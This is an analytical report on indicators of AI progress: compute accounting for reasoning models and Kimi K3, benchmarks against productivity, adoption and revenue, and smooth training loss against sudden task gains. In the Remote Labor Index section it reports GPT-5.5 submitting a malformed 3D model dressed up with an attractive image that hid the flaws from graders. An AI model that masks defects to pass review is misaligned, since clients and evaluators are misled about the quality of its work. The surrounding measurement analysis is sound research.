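Extra compute had come to improve performance most in post-training rather than pretraining. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimated that the new reinforcement learning methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a developer could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million while keeping post-training spending at $2 million. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a tenfold difference in compute is worth as much as 1.3 years of normal efficiency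 gains. A monitor counting only pretraining would have recorded that whole gain as a single jump.

Counting reinforcement learning compute would barely have helped at first. If it is 1% of pretraining compute, doubling it raises the total by only 1%, so the early improvement was partly a true gain in training efficiency. The uncounted compute then grew quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. For R1, the first reasoning model with detailed public figures, Epoch AI estimated that the main round of reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining. DeepSeek's later cost figure suggests closer to 5%.

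Reasoning models also use far more compute to answer a question. R1's answers averaged about 4,000 tokens during training, and an answer of that length takes at least ten times as much compute as a direct 400-token answer from the same model. When users ask the questions, the training total includes none of this compute.

An alarm in autumn 2024 would have correctly signalled an important change, since the acceleration dated to April 2024 roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but it would have been wrong to take it as evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Amodei's simpler explanation for the steep gains was that spending on reinforcement learning was still tiny, so raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million made a huge difference. This also helps explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1 so quickly. Amodei expected that catching up would stop being so easy once everyone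 was spending heavily.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Up to GPT-4, each whole-numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that on that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ calculations for pretraining. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model.

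The two models came out just over five months apart. At the trend rate of sixfold a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 2.2 in that time. If reasoning methods reduced it by a factor of ten, the trend leaves a factor of about 4.5 unexplained, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

But GPT-4.5 is a misleading starting point because it wasn't a reasoning model. The gap between it and GPT-5 includes the whole gain from reasoning, which OpenAI had introduced almost a year before GPT-5. GPT-5's real predecessor was o3, a reasoning model from April 2025 with an ECI of 147.1. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have risen from there to about 151.4 by GPT-5's release in August. GPT-5 scores 150, slightly below that trend.

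Epoch AI attributes the smaller run mostly to time pressure. OpenAI faced strong competition, especially in coding, and reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more high-quality training data than it had. So the company put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run took less.

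Epoch AI also asks whether a smaller model's total training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated training data for it. There is no agreed answer, and the choice affects both alarms and laws that set thresholds in training compute.

The compute used in the largest training runs is a poor proxy for the compute used in the best models. The largest runs grew about fivefold a year, or 56-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4, while the increase for most of the best models was less than threefold. An analyst who relied on the largest runs would have greatly overestimated the compute behind the frontier and could have missed a real gain in efficiency.

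### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said anyone would be able to download its weights. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the release with the estimates of a 6 to 12 month Chinese lag that had reassured US policymakers.

Many people assume that Chinese developers have less compute, but nobody outside Moonshot can calculate a residual for K3. The company did not disclose how many chips, training tokens or chip hours it used, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, which guessed that Moonshot had thousands of Nvidia's older Hopper-class chips but no large clusters of newer ones. But K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so training it on the same amount of data as V3 would take 2.8 times V3's compute.

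Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than Kimi K2, which was about a year older. This gain is close to the slower published estimates of the yearly trend and well below sixfold.

The capability data don't show a break either. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that an unofficial early estimate of K3's ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend line. The Decoder reported that K3 came first in a test of front-end web coding but solved only about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, on which some US models score close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found K3 significantly behind the newest models. The coding test would have triggered an alarm that the ECI trend would not have.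 The evidence so far favours relying on the ECI trend, although an official score with a full set of benchmarks could change that.

US officials suggested that Moonshot had distilled American models. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) replied that there was no evidence for this. Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying alone could produce a model like Kimi K3. If a copy departs from its teacher's behaviour in 1% of steps, it has a 63% chance of departing at least once in a 100-step task, and imitation doesn't teach it how to recover. K3 came second on a test of long office projects, which is weak evidence that Moonshot did more than copy.

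Investors reacted differently this time. Nvidia lost 4.6%, while Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, lost 35.1%. Taboga thinks investors were responding to a new competitor rather than to cheaper AI, but warns that a wider fall in chip shares and the war with Iran also affected prices on those days. K3's tokens cost about half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it used so many that running the whole Intelligence Index cost only 29% less.

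### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Clearest example | What happens when an analyst checks |
|---|---|---|
| A true jump in efficiency | V3's design | The gap remains after all the compute is counted |
| Compute spent where no one was counting | Reinforcement learning, long answers, teacher models | The gap shrinks as each is added |
| A cost reported on a different basis | $5.6 million against billions | The gap mostly disappears when both figures cover one run |

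Checking the cost basis first makes sense because it is quick. DeepSeek listed the costs it excluded in the same document as the $5.6 million figure, a month before the market fell. Uncounted compute takes longer to find. OpenAI kept o1's training secret, and outsiders first saw the method in detail four months later, in DeepSeek's R1 paper.

Only the part of a gap that remains after both checks is evidence of better algorithms or data. That part deserves the strongest response because other developers can apply the same methods to much larger stocks of chips. The explanations can also overlap, as they did with reasoning models. These models really did need less training compute at first, but within a year much of their further progress depended on compute that the old indicator left out.

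## Benchmark gains against productivity, adoption and revenue

Counting all of a model's compute can help explain why it became more capable, but it doesn't show whether the extra capability is useful. To judge that, an analyst can compare benchmark scores with the results of using AI at work. The two often diverge. A higher score can make people richer only if workers finish their tasks sooner, firms adopt the tool, and the savings exceed its cost. High scores and a flat economy could therefore mean that the tests are misleading, that the benefits haven't arrived yet, or that nobody has measured them properly.

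### METR's trial of software developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They paid 16 software developers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that the developers had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

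Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed the cut had been 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists a cut of 38%.

Screen recordings showed that developers working with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They produced 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take, so measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a large gain even though productivity fell.

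Good benchmark scores are compatible with this result. In preliminary tests, AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation, tests or the required formatting. Such code may pass automatic tests, but the maintainers of a project with high standards won't accept it until someone adds what is missing.

The trial is weaker evidence about AI's effect on programmers in general. These developers knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. METR (2025) considered people's poor judgement of their own speed-up a much more robust lesson than the slowdown itself.

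### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The table shows the measured effects METR (2026) reported for both experiments. A negative number means AI saved time.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
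| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers appear to have gone from a clear loss to a clear gain, but the intervals are wide. METR considers the new data very weak evidence of how much had changed, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI.

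An experiment can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose 100 tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 90% on the other 30. The saving across all 100 tasks is 30.5%, but if developers submit only the first 70, the experiment measures 5%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low, although the missing tasks and developers seemed to be a minority. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, adjusted for the mix of tasks and developers using assumptions chosen to favour AI, which raised the overall estimated speed-up from about 6% to 20%.

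This flaw could badly distort a divergence alarm, because it gets worse as AI improves. If the tools became too useful for people to give up, measured productivity would stay flat while capability rose, and the gap would wrongly look like evidence against the benchmarks.

METR has since piloted a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. One task can't represent research as a whole, and the ratio doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. But repeating the exercise with each new model would produce the regular productivity indicator that an alarm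 needs.

### What workers report

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-priority jobs so easy that people start doing them. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly advance the project.

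Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These figures imply that productivity rose by 54% in the first year and would rise by 25% in the second, so they don't suggest that respondents expected an acceleration.

There are several reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported increases of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

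A constant exaggeration would have little effect on an alarm based on growth. If everyone reports double the true figure in every survey, the doubling cancels out when the growth rate is calculated. This works only if the same people answer the same question each year, as METR hopes to arrange. The 2025 figure came from memory, and people who have got used to better tools may remember the past as worse than it was.

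### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good, meaning a reasonable client would accept it.

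In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or about six of 240 projects. Many failures were basic, such as corrupt files, or eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed the model of that name at 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

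Benchmarks and usefulness may never have diverged here, although a year earlier this looked like a strong case of benchmarks overstating usefulness, and the gap has since closed very quickly. The ECI's equation predicts that scores on a hard test will stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly. For four models, the table compares an S-shaped curve of this kind, fitted to the first and last, with a straight line through the same two.

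| Model | ECI | RLI, straight line | RLI, S-curve | RLI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | fitted | fitted | 1.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 22% | 11% | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 28% | 17% | 17.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | fitted | fitted | 41.3% |

The S-curve fits both middle models more closely. Two models are too few to confirm the S-curve, and Epoch AI has revised its scores between versions. Still, a plot of the raw percentages would have shown stagnation and then a sudden break, even though the RLI may only have kept pace with the general index. An alarm should therefore put both indicators on a suitable scale before comparing them.

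Better models also don't account for the whole rise. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, agents could spend up to $30 per project when the index launched. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices. Agents also had up to 24 hours, better software and a second AI that criticised drafts until the first had improved them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with the new set-up and the $50 limit, so some of Fable 5's lead may have come from its higher limit.

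Scores also depend on who grades the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing human evaluators with an AI agent, the agent gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and included an attractive picture from an image generator, which hid the flaws from any judge who didn't open the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, but a switch from human to automated grading would look like a jump in capability.

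Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work, because the index leaves out teamwork and jobs that involve talking to the client. Tests of ordinary office work also give less impressive results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and the two best models averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

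### Adoption, profit and revenue

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, but use at work is rising only gradually. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. The two surveys cover different populations, which is the only reason more companies seem to profit from AI than use it, so the difference between the two figures isn't meaningful.

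Even large gains for users can make little difference to the whole economy at this level of adoption. Suppose a quarter of firms use AI, it helps with a fifth of their work, and it halves the time that work takes. If the firms are typical in size, the economy saves 2.5% of its working time. Spread over three years, that is less than one percentage point a year, which ordinary economic ups and downs could easily hide.

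By Todd's estimate, which again excludes Gemini, the frontier companies' combined revenue, by contrast, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then reached an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Anthropic's growing share explains some of this acceleration, but not all of it. If Anthropic grew tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.5-fold, Anthropic would have to start the year with 18% of the revenue for combined growth to be 4.7-fold, and with 69% for it to be eightfold. Anthropic had only just caught up with OpenAI by the spring. The rest of the acceleration came from a burst in which Anthropic's revenue tripled in three months, which Todd doubted could last because there wasn't enough compute to serve the demand.

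Developers' revenue was growing faster while the share of customers reporting any effect on profit did not change. These trends are compatible because a developer's revenue is its customers' cost. A company that spends $1 million on AI and saves $1 million adds to developers' revenue without increasing its own profit. If competition then forces it to cut prices, its own customers get the benefit. McKinsey's figure also ignores the size of the effect, so it would stay at 37% if the same companies gained ten times as much. Consumers' subscriptions add to developers' revenue without affecting business customers' profits.

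Revenue is hard to game because customers have to pay, so it is a good indicator of demand, though a poor one of productivity. An alarm that used both revenue and profit effects would need a separate baseline for each.

### Three explanations and what they predict

An analyst can try to separate the explanations by asking what each implies for the next year or two.

| Explanation | What should happen next |
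|---|---|
| Benchmarks overstate usefulness | New models score higher, but trials and paid work show little improvement |
| Adoption takes time | Results improve even without new models, starting with firms that reorganised early |
| Statistics miss the gains | Trials and company records show gains that national figures don't |

Benchmarks could overstate usefulness even if no developer gamed them. Hong and colleagues point out that test builders prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and that they aim more to distinguish new models from old ones than to compare AI with people. This explanation fits METR's early trial well but fits the evidence from late 2026 less well, because the newest models have brought large gains on commissioned projects and on METR's fixed research task.

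The best-known account of slow adoption is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out in a 2021 paper of that name. A major new technology benefits firms only after they have retrained people and redesigned their work. These changes cost money immediately, but national statistics mostly don't count what they create as an asset. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and too high later, which produces the J shape.

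Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. In the first year, ten of them stop producing and redesign the firm's procedures around AI. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten have built something of lasting value. The next year all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, which overstates the improvement because some of the output comes from the previous year's investment. A fall in productivity could therefore be an early sign of serious adoption, and an alarm that counted it as proof of AI's failure would signal the opposite of what was happening.

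*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) describes further gaps in the statistics. Firms usually rent AI through cloud subscriptions, which national accounts treat as a running cost even when they serve as investments. Price indices also fail to capture improvements in quality, and the resulting error could be large. For example, Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 completes 2.3 times as many RLI projects. If both models used the same number of tokens, the price of an accepted project would have fallen by about 65%, but an index of list prices would record only the 20% cut.

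Bad statistics can't explain METR's trial, which timed the work directly. They could, however, hide gains in the economy as a whole.

Bontadini and colleagues also propose a comparison that could serve as a divergence alarm. It uses the cost of AI-related capital, r, the wage, w, and the shares of income that go to that capital and to labour:

ln(AI share/labour share) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(w/r)

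Here σ measures how readily firms replace labour with AI as AI gets cheaper. If σ is 1.5, halving the cost of AI relative to wages should raise the ratio of AI's share to labour's by 41%. If the ratio outside the AI industry hardly moves, firms may not yet have made the organisational changes AI requires. But a σ of 1 would also leave the ratio unchanged, so the alarm works only with a good independent estimate of σ. The figures also need to exclude the few companies that build frontier models, because their investments dominate the totals.

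### When revenue outruns benchmarks

Revenue also sometimes accelerates while benchmark scores follow their old trend. In spring 2026, revenue growth was rising fast, but outside estimates put Mythos Preview close to the ECI trend.

A small gain in capability can greatly increase sales if it makes a product reliable enough to use. Todd estimated that Anthropic's coding tools could do an hour-long task for about $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. Given that price difference, whether customers buy a lot depends mostly on whether the tool works. Sales could therefore jump when it becomes reliable, even while benchmark scores rise at a steady rate.

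Revenue can also grow faster than benchmark scores because the tests are saturated or omit what customers value. This matters to anyone watching for danger, because customers may have discovered an ability that no benchmark covers. But revenue can also rise without any new capability, since firms may still be adopting models that have existed for a year, or a shortage of compute may be pushing up prices. Separating revenue into the number of customers, the amount each one uses and the price would help distinguish these causes. A rise in price alone is no sign of better AI, but if existing customers suddenly use far more at the same price, a change in what the models can do is a more likely cause.

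*Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. Clients seem to be asking for more, at least in AI-related work, even though AI's progress on the RLI might have been expected to reduce spending on Upwork, whose freelancers supplied most RLI projects. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and growth in AI-related projects could coincide with losses in others.

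### Allowing for an unknown lag

If productivity follows capability after a delay, comparing the two in the same quarter will produce false alarms. Comparing productivity with capability from an earlier quarter could correct for this, but nobody knows how long the delay is.

The lag between capability and revenue can't be measured while both grow at steady rates. If revenue grows 4.7-fold a year, a six-month delay makes it 2.2 times lower at every date than it would otherwise be, which looks the same as a permanent gap of that size. Measuring the lag requires a change in the pace of growth. The rate of capability growth roughly doubled around April 2024, and revenue growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025. That suggests a lag of about a year at most, but it is a single episode, and Anthropic's growing share of revenue accounts for some of the rise in revenue growth.

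Trying many lags and keeping the best fit also makes a false match more likely. If an analyst tests every lag from zero to four quarters, each with a 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 23%, assuming the tests are independent. Longer lags also leave fewer pairs to compare. With nine quarters of data, a four-quarter lag leaves only five.

Whether the gap keeps growing is more informative than its size. Suppose capability starts to rise by two units a quarter instead of one, and productivity does the same four quarters later. The gap widens by one unit a quarter for a year and then stays at four. If productivity never speeds up, the gap reaches eight after two years and keeps widening. The two cases look identical during the first year, so an alarm meant to show that benchmarks no longer track real-world results can't be reliable until the longest plausible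 lag has passed.

A workable rule would set in advance how long each indicator has to respond to a jump in capability. A repeat of METR's fixed-task experiment should show a gain within weeks, while revenue might take several quarters and company profits several years. Until that time has passed, a gap between the indicator and the benchmarks is unexplained but not alarming. If the indicator still hasn't responded by then, the analyst has a reason to question the benchmarks.

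A surge in sales may also come before a surge in capability, because revenue pays for compute, which helps to produce the next generation of models.

For some dangers, an alarm would come too late if it required economic evidence of a jump in capability. A developer can use a model in its own research before selling it, and a model limited to selected partners, such as Mythos Preview, may earn little revenue relative to its capability. An alarm for hacking or automated research should therefore respond to capability and to direct tests of researchers' productivity, regardless of revenue and profits.

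## Smooth training loss and sudden gains on tasks

A model's pretraining loss is the earliest indicator a developer has, available before anyone has tested or sold the model. It often diverges from task scores. The loss can fall smoothly for months while a task score stays at chance level and then rises sharply.

### What the loss averages over

Pretraining loss is the average error in predicting the next token. If a model gives a probability of pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its loss over n tokens is:

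L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Training loss here is measured in nats. At a loss of 2.2 nats, the correct token typically gets a probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%. At 2.0 nats it gets about 14%.

The loss falls smoothly because it averages over a vast amount of text, so no single skill affects it much. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and the probability a model assigns to the correct token in those places rises from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.6 nats, and a test of the skill would show a large jump, but the overall loss falls by only 0.0005 nats.

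### Emergent abilities and the scoring dispute

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² calculations, then improved sharply. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times as much compute, so a flat score across smaller models is weak evidence that larger ones will fail too.

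Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates most of these jumps. If an answer needs L correct steps and each step is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. The table uses L = 30.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
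| 80% | 24 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 27 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 98% | 29.4 | 55% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

If a task takes 30 steps and every step must be right, raising a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% gets it fewer than three more steps right on average, but raises its score from 4% to 74%. Small tests exaggerate the jump, because a model with 80% accuracy per step would get no answers right on a 100-question test 88% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model they tested scored better than chance.

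More than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual improvement. On six tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers fell while scores stayed near chance.

The same arithmetic may explain the jump in Remote Labor Index scores between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. If a typical project needed 30 correct steps, an increase in accuracy per step from 94.4% to 97.1% would be enough to produce that jump.

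### Jumps that survive finer scoring

Finer scoring doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same data and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including the knowledge test MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then rose.

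On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, C-Eval, the threshold remained when the team replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, or with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its score without getting better at identifying correct answers. On a test with four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to put 25% on every option, its score improves to 0.75.

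Part of the jump on MMLU comes from learning how to take the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned 56 models (trained them further) on similar multiple-choice questions. Among the older models, fine-tuning on 64,000 examples lowered the pretraining compute at which the jump began from 1.3 × 10²² calculations to 5.6 × 10²⁰, a factor of about 23. A straight line in the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. The jump also became smoother when the test didn't list the answer options and instead checked which answer the models gave the highest probability.

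At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The difference vanished after both groups received equal fine-tuning. A divergence alarm based on compute could therefore have registered practice at the type of test as a general gain in efficiency.

Abilities also appear earlier in training when the test format is easier. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested saved copies of one model from different stages of training. The model improved on analogies earlier when it could choose between answers than when it had to produce one.

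### Chance differences between training runs

Some jumps depend on luck, because training starts from random numbers and a different random seed can produce a model with different skills. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition with 200 seeds at each size and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, even where the most common result jumped.

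The team found a similar split on MMLU after randomly resetting parts of a small language model 80 times and retraining it. The split remained when they measured the loss on the answers instead of accuracy, so accuracy scoring alone didn't cause it. The 80 pretraining losses formed a single smooth cluster, so they didn't reveal the two groups.

A developer normally trains a large model only once, so it sees only one of the results that chance could have produced. If the chance of learning a skill is 20% at one size and 60% at the next, a developer that trains one model of each size has a 48% chance of seeing the skill appear at the larger size and an 8% chance of seeing it disappear. Neither result would reveal the gradual change in the odds.

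*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies when skills appear during training, using ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. On a simple repetition task, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing varied from seed to seed, but larger models learned the task earlier on average.

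A change in attention caused the jump. Copying attention patterns from the model just after the jump into the model just before it recovered most of the gain. The probability of the correct answer was almost no use as an early warning here, although the saved copies of the model were mostly 1,000 training steps apart, and a short rise could have occurred between them.

### Reinforcement learning

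Pretraining loss is even less useful once reinforcement learning begins, because it stops changing when pretraining ends. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a small model on programming puzzles that it had failed in all 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions did not improve the model, because it produced none to reinforce.

The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This score levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. From there, they rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Partial credit showed early that the model was learning something, but a monitor could easily have mistaken the plateau that followed for failure.

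*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of such plateaus. When a model almost never completes long tasks, it learns little from them directly. But training on shorter tasks keeps improving the skills needed for long ones, even after scores on the short tasks stop rising. Saturated scores on easy tests and near-zero scores on hard ones therefore don't prove that training has stalled.

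Early success on a task doesn't guarantee a sudden gain later. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes difficult training examples on which models keep earning occasional rewards but never improve. An alarm that treats any partial success as the start of a sudden gain would give false warnings on such examples.

### Forecasting a jump

Fine-tuning can reveal how close a model is to a jump. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this into a forecast:

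1. Take saved copies of a small model that still performs at about chance level on the task.
2. Fine-tune them on different amounts of task data. More data makes the jump appear at a higher pretraining loss, and so in a weaker model.
3. Fit a curve relating the loss at which the jump starts to the amount of data.
4. Extend the curve down to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains. This gives the loss at which the jump should start without fine-tuning.

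On four benchmarks, the forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true starting point. The team then withheld the more advanced copies to test how early the method worked. The table converts the results into time in two ways, using the earlier estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed sixfold a year.

| Benchmark | Compute at the jump, relative to the forecast | Notice from compute growth alone | Notice with efficiency gains too |
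|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 4.3× | 11 months | 5 months |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.9× | 10 months | 5 months |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3× | 6 months | 3 months |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9× | 5 months | 2 months |

These are useful warning times, but the benchmarks are old and simple. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Meta's Llama 2 would start to succeed on a harder programming test at about 325 billion parameters, but they had no model large enough to check this. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. Forecasting becomes much easier once small models have some success. OpenAI had predicted results on such tasks from models with 1,000 times less compute.

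Another approach is to look inside the model. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when models learn to continue a repeated sequence. The formula uses only two training settings and explains 97% of the variation in timing, but it predicts the same point in training for every random seed.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when the same skill would appear for each seed and came closest to testing such a forecast as an alarm. Howe trained 30 tiny models on an artificial language and monitored them for an internal precursor of the skill, a part of the model that attends to the previous token. The skill appeared a median of 975 steps after the precursor, or about 15% of the training run. An alarm based on training loss gave only 50 steps' notice, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. The models'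 behaviour also improved slightly before the jump, but the improvement did not help predict when the jump would come.

Howe also measured false alarms, using models that could never learn the skill. The precursor gave no false alarms in ten runs with the original language, but it gave one in each of ten runs with a second language, where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. Requiring both the precursor and a slight improvement in behaviour removed these false alarms and still gave 1,900 steps' notice of the real jumps.

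The result suggests that a jump may be predictable from a model's internals even when its timing looks random from the model's behavior. However, Howe knew in advance which mechanism to look for, and nobody has identified a comparable precursor for jumps in hacking or automated research.

### Choosing a baseline and a finer measure

An alarm that went off whenever training loss fell but a task score didn't rise would go off for every skill a model hasn't learned yet. A better baseline is a curve of task score against loss that is flat above some level of loss and rises below it. The alarm would then flag a model that succeeds at a loss where earlier models scored no better than chance. This works only within one family of models, because losses on different training data aren't comparable.

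Averaging the training loss with the task score would make a sudden gain on the task look smaller, as including flat compute does to a jump in capability. Before the gain, the falling loss would keep raising the index, suggesting steady progress on a skill the model doesn't yet have.

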